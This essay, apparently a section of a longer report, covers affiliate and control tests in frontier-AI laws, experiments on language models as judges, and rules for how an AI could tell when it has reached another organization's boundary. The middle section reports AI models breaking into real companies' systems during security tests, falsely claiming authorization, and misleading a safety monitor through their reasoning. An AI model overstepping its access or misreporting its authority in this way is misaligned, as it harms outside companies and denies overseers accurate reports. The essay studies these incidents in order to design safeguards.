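New York's original law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead uses California's revenue test and affiliate clause. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and its definition of a large developer is similar.

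The most obvious gap in the affiliate clause is that neither California nor New York defines "control". Suppose Dogwood trains a frontier model and has revenue of $200 million, while Alder, which owns 30% of Dogwood, has revenue of $400 million. Dogwood is a large developer, rather than an ordinary one, only if Alder's stake amounts to control. Foreign investment officials might well treat the stake as control, but a program that checks for more than half the votes would not.

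California's affiliate clause applies only to revenue, so companies might avoid the law by splitting the training of a model between them. Suppose Alder trains a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and Birch continues the training with another 0.7 × 10²⁶. The model is over the limit, since later training counts towards its total. But the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power "the person" used, and neither company used enough by itself. A court could reject this reading, particularly since SB 53 tells judges to interpret it liberally. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) deals with the problem more directly by counting a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person.

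Putting the training and the sale of a model in separate companies might also work. Developers have to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, meaning when they make it available to a third party, but neither law specifies whether an affiliate counts as one. If it doesn't, a laboratory could pass its model to a sister company without deploying it. The sister company could then sell access to the public without having trained any models itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only deploys or hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York's law. A judge would probably resist a reading that defeats the duty to report, but the text doesn't rule it out.

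New laboratories can also escape the large category without restructuring. A company that has raised $5 billion from many small investors but not yet sold anything has no revenue and perhaps no affiliates. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that a federal draft would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the basic duties. If that figure excluded affiliates' revenue, a company could again avoid the duties by moving its laboratory into an empty subsidiary.

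New York's law also requires large developers to report who owns them. A privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the past five years, which would show whether Alder had sold its stake just before a deadline. If a developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only owners with 50% or more, so a shareholder with 49% would not appear. The penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is $1,000 a day. Cooley finds no equivalent in California's law, though Illinois has a similar requirement.

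Few developers would give up control of a laboratory just to escape these duties, because the penalties for violating them are low. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of a developer at the threshold. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation. Such low penalties also give developers little reason to comply.

Lawmakers expected the definitions to change. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust who counted as a developer. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed this power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The state's technology department must now recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

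AI companies also restructure for reasons that have little to do with size thresholds. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. It can't have done this to escape a $500 million threshold, since its own revenue was many times larger. The non-profit foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. An AI that looked only at percentages would have mistaken Microsoft for the more powerful owner.

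## How AI systems apply rules, standards and limits of scope

It takes judgment to decide whether Microsoft or the foundation has more power over OpenAI, or whether Alder's 30% of Dogwood amounts to "substantial influence". Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI systems answer such questions about companies, but researchers have given language models the same simulated court cases that they gave to real judges. One of those cases came in two versions, one governed by a rule and the other by a standard.

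### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly edited appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, although law professors had predicted the opposite.

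In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. They then tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides only by the legal rules.

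A formalist AI would be hard to persuade with a story about Dogwood's struggling small shareholders. That is useful if the story is a ploy, but less useful if it is a good reason for an exception.

### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) compared a rule with a standard. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident case with connections to both states. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to follow a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Judges told they sat in South Dakota had to follow a standard that called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which meant weighing connections such as where the accident happened and where the parties lived. The researchers also varied the accident's location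 and which party seemed more sympathetic.

They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no evidence that sympathy had any effect. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann said there was stronger evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, and noted that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap it. Only seven or eight judges decided each of the eight versions of the case, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

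According to the researchers' own summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident anyway. A clerk who has to look for "substantial influence" might similarly just check for a 50% stake.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the accident case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the governing law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges had followed it in only about half of their decisions, roughly the rate expected from choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law at random.

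The comparison may be a little unfair to the judges, because Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, though they accept that a standard leaves judges some discretion. Researchers also need an accepted answer to score how well a standard was applied. American courts have been explaining the "most significant relationship" for decades, and the judges and models had all the relevant facts in the file. There is far less guidance on "effective control" in the American tax code, and Alder's managers hold most of the facts about Elm. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a well-explained standard when nobody is withholding facts, but weak evidence of how well it would judge Elm.

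### Whether an AI should bend the law

Posner doubts that perfect obedience is a virtue. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which may not show how judges really decide. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary Claude wrote for Posner and Saran, who lightly edited it, suggests that judges' departures from strict law may be an essential part of judging.

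This argument fits the war-crimes appeal better than the accident case. The judges in the appeal at least responded to something about the defendant, but sympathy had no detectable effect in the accident case, so it is hard to say what wisdom the judges showed there by departing from the law. A judge who bends the law also gives reasons in public, and a higher court can reverse the decision, whereas a supplier's AI may offer neither protection.

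Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between law and justice. They ran six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

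Being asked for reasons or given precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The result on precedents seems inconsistent with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war-crimes appeal. Perhaps precedent was the main legal basis for deciding that appeal, while in these experiments the models already had a rule to follow.

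Whoever writes a boundary constraint for such a model therefore has to decide in advance how to balance a fixed rule against a broad standard. A model told to apply an "at least 50 percent" rule would probably let even an obvious attempt at evasion succeed, while one told to treat companies fairly might ignore the 50 percent line even in easy cases.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This consistency is usually an advantage, but a company trying to evade a ban could exploit it. If a front company's paperwork satisfies an AI once, it will probably do so every time, even though a second human clerk might have rejected it.

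A sentencing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), treats the judges' average sentence as a conservative benchmark for accuracy. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. But a program that always gave the usual sentence for the offence might also do well, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of good judgment.

Models can also reproduce judgments that depart from legal doctrine if someone asks for them. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. Each decision came from a new session, so a model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. Like people, the models gave more weight to whether conduct was socially normal than to whether its benefits outweighed its costs,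 the reverse of what textbooks teach.

However, Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter than at estimating how much each one matters. This weakness would be serious in Dogwood's case, because few people would deny that a 30% stake gives Alder some influence, and the dispute would be over how much.

### The same question in different words

A model may give different answers to the same hard question, even though variation was low in Katz and Zamir's experiments. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models given the same facts and law often reached different conclusions. The questions came from appeals that had divided the judges, so the models were inconsistent on cases where experts also disagree.

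In a larger test reported by Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about interpreting legal texts, using more than 800,000 queries. Answers changed over time, even from the same model. Irrelevant context also changed them. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. The models agreed on clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle, and Chen suggests that such agreement could help identify questions on which people also agree.

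A supplier could use this by asking its AI about Dogwood in several different wordings and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign that the case is borderline. Dogwood could also use it, by rewording its request until the AI accepts. If the AI would refuse a borderline company 70% of the time, and each new wording gets an independent answer, a company that tries five wordings has an 83% chance of at least one acceptance. The supplier can prevent this by recording the first decision and keeping to it until the facts change. It would also need to recheck borderline decisions when it changed models, because the new model could reverse them even if the companies hadn't changed.

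### Models that hear an advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, come closest to testing what happens when a party argues to win. They chose 15 appeals that had divided judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of different ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups of the same or other models judged them in 24,000 trials. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if one advocate won much more than half the time, the likely reason was its arguments rather than the merits of the cases.

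For any two advocates, their measure of persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, it won about 60% to 63% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 66% to 79% of the time with those same judges, and over 90% of the time with one DeepSeek model.

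The least persuadable judge by this measure was a small OpenAI model with almost no reasoning. That may not make it a good judge because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one would also score low. They had no human judges for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would do better. All the judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently.

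The advocates also had to work with fixed facts, which is a big limitation. Alder's managers could restructure a company before the AI examined it, or show the AI only the contracts that made Elm look independent. No published experiment seems to test a model against a party that can do this. Fir would have a further advantage, because a supplier's AI would usually receive Fir's arguments for serving it and none against.

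### Real companies mistaken for targets

In these experiments, someone asked the model the legal question. But an AI at work has to notice on its own that it has reached another organization's boundary, and several models failed to do so in 2026.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't say which systems were in scope. They also told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests.

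Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) at first described the problem as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had also been misaligned, pursuing the task recklessly and interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, about 1% of the model's steps clearly identified the systems as real. The model could recognize the evidence in isolation, but rarely did so during a task that the evidence would have required it to stop.

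Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with edited evidence. At one point in the incident, when the signs that the system was real were made stronger, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and in 22% of those replays it started looking for a simulated alternative.

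An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It mistook neighbouring systems for those of other contestants and broke into one of them. It eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target and the network could reach it. When investigators asked whether the model had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always acknowledged that no one had. Unprompted, it raised the question of ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of replays.

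The table shows how often it acted against the real company when the investigators added different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence added | Any action | Changes to data, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record for the web address, showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
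| A firmer prohibition in the user's instructions | 0% | 0% |

These replays are limited because they start in the middle of a task, other models classified much of the output, and small changes in a question could change the answer. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

In simulated versions of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about that, so it is unclear how they would behave with a real company.

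### Whether a boundary test would have helped

The companies in these incidents were easier cases than Elm. They had no known connection to the exercises, so the registration test alone would have been enough to separate them from the intended targets, with no need to consider ownership or integration. Opus 4.7 would have needed more than a name search to apply that test. A near-identical name is weak evidence of identity, as the work on matching records shows, and the fictional company had no identifier to compare with the real one's.

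But correctly identifying the company would not have been enough. The registration record for the web address made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model already accepted that the company was real. The model needed to ask whether the company had consented. The notice on the company's system worked much better because it addressed consent directly.

Limiting the task to named systems would have made the problem easier still, because the AI wouldn't have had to work out who owned any others. Anthropic tested a reminder of such a limit on Mythos 5, and the model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A business could repeat the limit before each risky action or, better, block access to all other systems so that the limit doesn't depend on the AI's attention.

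A separate check on each action could also help if it doesn't rely on the acting model's account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

The models also needed an acceptable way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon an impossible task, but a misconfiguration prevented this, and the model later broke into an outsider's system. When the investigators gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, it always used it within four turns of losing its target.

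Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions there too, so this can go wrong even when the access is intended.

To apply a test of organizational boundaries, an AI also needs a particular organization in mind, and Mythos 5 didn't always have one. In its own incident, it published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model couldn't have looked up their owners beforehand, because it didn't know who they would be. A protective constraint would have to forbid that kind of release even when the AI can't identify whose consent it lacks.

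## Combining a formal default with a functional override

Fir and Elm are harder to place than the companies in those exercises, because a correct register entry for either can still leave out Alder. The same difficulty often arises in banking and tax law, where lawmakers set a test that anyone can check, then let officials or courts depart from it in some cases.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

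Under American banking law, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of a class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. Because investors could stay just below both thresholds, Congress in 1970 let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, also decide that a company controls a bank if it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has made this standard more predictable with a set of presumptions of control. They depend on the investor's share of the votes and of the total equity, its seats on the board, managers who work for both companies, contractual rights over decisions, and business dealings between the two. As Arnold & Porter (2020) explain, the larger the stake, the fewer and weaker the other ties need to be. If Dogwood were a bank, Alder's 30% would amount to control without any presumption. If Alder cut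 its stake to 20%, a few other ties might be enough for control to be presumed.

These presumptions are rebuttable, but the investor, which holds the contracts, has to produce the evidence. After a preliminary finding of control, the investor has 30 days to respond and can ask for a hearing.

A safe harbour works in the other direction, by promising that certain arrangements will not count against anyone. The six minority protections in the CFIUS definition of control are close to this. A safe harbour saves honest companies a lot of worry, but it also shows evaders which arrangements to use. It should therefore cover only arrangements that are harmless even when someone chooses them to evade the rule. For example, a supplier could promise not to question orders under $500, but not if Alder could get what it wants by placing a thousand of them.

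### A Canadian anti-avoidance rule, step by step

An anti-avoidance rule applies to people who have already satisfied the formal test. Canada has had a general one in its income tax law since 1988. Despite its name it is a standard, of the kind Weisbach recommends as a backstop. In the version that the courts applied to the cases below, the tax authority could deny a tax saving if the answer to all three of these questions was yes:

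1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction, meaning one carried out mainly to get it?
3. Was the transaction abusive, in that it defeated the purpose of the provisions it relied on?

Woods (2026) applied these steps for Canada's Federal Court of Appeal in *His Majesty the King v. DAC Investment Holdings Inc*. Canada taxes investment income more heavily in a "Canadian-controlled private corporation", so that people can't postpone tax by keeping their investments in a company. One condition of that status is incorporation in Canada. DAC, an Ontario company, took over some shares that were about to be sold. Fifteen days later it moved its registration to the British Virgin Islands, though its management stayed in Ontario. After another 15 days it sold the shares at a gain of about 2.4 million Canadian dollars.

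DAC conceded the first two steps, so only abuse was in dispute. The Tax Court found none, reasoning that the law lets a company move from one tax regime to another and that DAC had given up some advantages by moving. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that the move had almost no effect on DAC apart from the tax saving and that allowing it would make the heavier tax optional. Both courts relied on the same agreed facts and heard no witnesses. Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning* traces such disagreements to how courts state the law's purpose, since a small change in wording can reverse the outcome. DAC asked for permission to appeal in April 2026, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *DAC Investment Holdings Inc. v. His Majesty the King* (2026).

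An earlier case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), concerned control itself. A struggling company had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax credits. A new owner that acquired control and changed the business could not have used the losses. An investor therefore avoided taking a majority of the votes but used an investment agreement to get what the court called the "functional equivalent" of control. The court upheld the denial of nearly $65 million in deductions. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts point out in their paper *Deans Knight* that the ordinary test of control would have ignored the terms of that agreement.

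### How often the override succeeds

The Government of Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* counts about 1,600 cases in which auditors considered the rule up to March 2021. The tax authority applied it in roughly 80% of them, but only as a fallback argument in about half of those. Few of these disputes reach a judge. Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown?* (2025) found 82 court cases since 1988 in which the rule was an issue.

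By September 2013 the government had won 28 of the 54 cases that had gone to court, or 52%, according to International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. Its losses show that specialists with the documents in front of them often misjudge what a court will call abusive, though the error rate across all uses of the rule may be lower, because taxpayers with hopeless cases have little reason to sue. Rotfleisch & Samulovitch's *Case Comment* (2026) reports that the same appeal court rejected the government's use of the rule against Quebecor three months before its decision on DAC.

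Britain's general anti-abuse rule has a higher threshold. It covers only arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" (quoted in Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour*). Taxpayers who challenge the rule and lose can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax, which Tax Journal suggests is why they rarely appeal. The first tribunal case in which the tax authority relied on an opinion from the rule's advisory panel came in 2023, ten years after the rule was introduced, and the tribunal decided it on ordinary tax law. There is therefore very little evidence of how judges would apply the test.

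Canada had the opposite problem in 2022. The rule generally took back only the tax saving, with interest, and the tax authority kept finding schemes that the courts had already rejected. A supplier's AI that only refuses Fir's order has the same weakness, because Alder loses nothing by trying again under another name.

### A procedure for an AI

Nobody seems to have published a procedure of this kind for an AI. The one below is an original construction from parts of these laws:

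1. **Identify the entity.** Find its register entry and number. If more than one entry fits, ask.
2. **Retrieve the declared owners.** Note the source and date of each record.
3. **Apply the threshold that is in force that day.** The answer is below, at or above, or unknown. For a ban, "at or above" creates a presumption that the customer can rebut if the law behind the ban allows it.
4. **Look for listed warning signs.** Examples are an address shared with a barred company, an owner who appears at hundreds of unrelated companies, and a registration date just after the ban.
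5. **Decide, ask or refuse.** Ask if the answer could change the decision and is worth the trouble of getting.

The list in step 4 should be written in advance, because an AI that may count anything odd as evidence can find something odd about any company. As in export control, the AI should ask about a warning sign before refusing. The instructions must also clearly specify when the AI may depart from the default, since the models in the legal experiments tended to follow a rule rigidly once they had one.

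Step 5 needs a decision threshold. Let p be the probability that two entities are really one, A the cost of joining them wrongly, and B the cost of separating them wrongly. Joining them costs (1 − p)A on average, and separating them costs pB. Joining is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If joining wrongly is nine times as bad, it is 90%.

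For Fir, p is the probability that the nominee acts for Alder, which is a hidden fact. For Dogwood, everyone may agree that Alder owns 30%, and p is then the probability that whoever wrote the constraint would count Alder and Dogwood as one organization.

### Fir under both constraints

The first case is the ban on Alder, with invented costs. Refusing an honest customer costs that customer and the supplier a total of $20,000, and serving a front for Alder does $30,000 of harm. The threshold is 20,000 / (20,000 + 30,000), or 40%.

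In the earlier example of 10,000 new customers, one pattern in the ownership records picked out 60 fronts and 98 honest customers. If Fir shows that pattern, p is 38%, just below the level at which the AI would turn it away. The AI should ask for the signed statement of ownership suggested earlier. Suppose 60% of fronts refuse to sign, but only 5% of honest customers do. If Fir refuses to sign, p rises to 88% and the AI turns it away. If Fir signs, p falls to about 20% and the AI serves it.

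Without asking the question, the AI would serve every customer with this pattern, at an average cost of about $11,400 each. Asking reduces the average to about $5,200, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about $6,200.

The result depends on whose losses count. A supplier that counted only its own lost profit, say $2,000, would have a threshold of about 6% and would turn away all 158 customers, although 98 of them are honest. The author of the ban should therefore set A and B, and include the customer's loss in A.

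Now suppose one of Alder's managers tells an AI that it may enter Fir's systems. If the AI wrongly treats the two as one organization, it will intrude on Fir, which might cost $500,000. If it wrongly treats them as separate, it will ask Fir's officers for a permission that Alder could have given, and the delay might cost $500. The AI should treat them as one only if the probability that they are exceeds 500,000 / 500,500, or 99.9%. Even the 88% from Fir's refusal to sign is far below that. The AI can therefore reject Fir's order because Fir probably belongs to Alder, and still ask Fir's officers before it opens Fir's files.

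### An AI that reasons its way in

A threshold of 99.9% protects less than it seems to, because the AI estimates p itself. An AI that needs to finish a task inside Elm's computers could collect evidence that Elm is only a department of Alder. All of the evidence could be true, and the AI could conclude that p is 99.95% and enter them with Alder's permission. Nobody could check such a figure without thousands of similar cases. The break-ins by Anthropic's models showed that this danger is real.

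A one-way override keeps the estimate out of that decision. Evidence of how companies function may add protection but never remove it. Every registered company can still refuse entry to its own systems, whatever the AI concludes about who runs it. The AI can use evidence of function to extend Alder's refusal to Elm. It can also use it to decide to ask permission from a division that runs as a separate business, as Lexis did inside Mead, or from an unregistered tenants' campaign.

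Canadian tax law has a similar asymmetry. Only the tax minister can apply the anti-avoidance rule, so a taxpayer can't use it to escape a structure it chose. DAC tried something close to this after the court had looked past its foreign registration to take away the tax saving. It asked for the three-year reassessment deadline of a Canadian-controlled company instead of the four years that applied to it, which would have made the tax bill too late. Woods refused because the law allows only adjustments that deny the benefit. The government had dropped an earlier, broader wording.

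Under the one-way override, the AI will sometimes ask a nominee who knows nothing, and an urgent repair to shared computers may have to wait for Elm's officers even though Alder runs everything. Elm's officers could avoid these problems by signing a standing consent in advance. Alder may well tell them to sign, but the AI would then be relying on a document from Elm instead of its own theory about Elm.

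The restriction can't apply to bans in the same form, because a ban needs the override to reach companies that the formal test would let through. A wrongful refusal also does harm, but a person can usually reverse it the next day, while nobody can undo an AI's reading of a company's files. The AI must also keep the two kinds of finding separate, so that it never treats a finding that the ban covers Fir as permission to enter Fir's systems.

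### Splitting for extra protection

If the override is one-way, so that function can never remove protection, Alder gains protection with every company it registers. The AI would have to treat Alder's 11 companies in the shared warehouse as separate organizations, however obvious the scheme was.

The remedy suggested for the warehouse, a shared quota of votes and requests for the whole group, can fix this without weakening any company's right to keep an AI out of its files. Votes and free requests are shared because more for Alder means less for everybody else. Each company can keep its full right to exclude an AI, since using it takes nothing from its neighbours.

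Strictly speaking, this is an exception to the one-way override, because evidence about the group reduces what each company gets. It can also hurt real companies. If Birch were a tenant, Alder could use up the whole quota by noon, which would hurt the owners of the other 40% of Birch. A small guaranteed minimum for each company would help. Five requests a day at $1 each are worth $1,825 a year, less than the $5,000 a year that an extra company cost to run in the earlier example, so nobody would register one just to get them. Birch would also have to share the vote with Alder, and that problem has no similarly easy fix.

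Shared quotas also work only for groups the AI can identify. Fir would get its own vote and its own 100 requests, because no public record connects it to Alder. The warehouse could require each tenant to declare its group before voting, and take away its vote if the declaration is false. That would discourage some fronts, but not those that expect to stay hidden.

### Who checks the AI, and what it writes down

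According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *General anti-avoidance rule (GAAR)*, the agency consults a committee with members from the finance and justice departments before it applies the rule, unless the committee has already reviewed a similar case. A supplier could copy this on a small scale by letting the AI apply the default by itself and having a person outside the sales department review each refusal that rests on the override. In the example, about 41 of 10,000 new customers show the pattern and refuse to sign. At half a day each, reviewing their cases would take about 20 working days.

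Britain uses a panel of outside tax professionals, whose opinions are not binding but carry weight. The panel is still active, and found another pay scheme unreasonable in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026). Suppliers could set up a similar panel for disputed refusals and publish its opinions without the companies' names, which would create the precedents that secret investment reviews don't. The British panel has two weaknesses to avoid. The tax authority's own commissioners appoint its members, according to *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Also, at least 80% of the 19 opinions examined in Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) concerned contrived employment schemes, so they gave little guidance on anything else.

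No reviewer can do much without a record. In 2012 the Canadian committee reportedly approved 77 of the 80 cases referred to it. When the country's auditor general tried to confirm this, a third of the decisions in the period under audit had no documentation, as International Tax Review reports. An AI can easily do better by recording:

- the entity's number and register, and the owners it found, with dates
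- the threshold it applied and the version of the law or policy that set it
- every warning sign it looked for, including those it did not find
- its estimate of p, and the values of A and B
- what it asked, what the company answered and who gave any consent
- the decision, the reviewer's name and what evidence would change the result

The reviewer should see the evidence before the AI's reasoning, because that reasoning could mislead a person as it misled Anthropic's monitor. Under a protective constraint, the review has to happen before the AI enters anything.

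The supplier should give the customer less detail than the reviewer. Telling Fir exactly which warning signs counted against it would help an honest Fir correct a mistake, but it would also help Alder hide its next front company. The supplier could instead give Fir the main reason for the refusal and name the documents that would change the decision.
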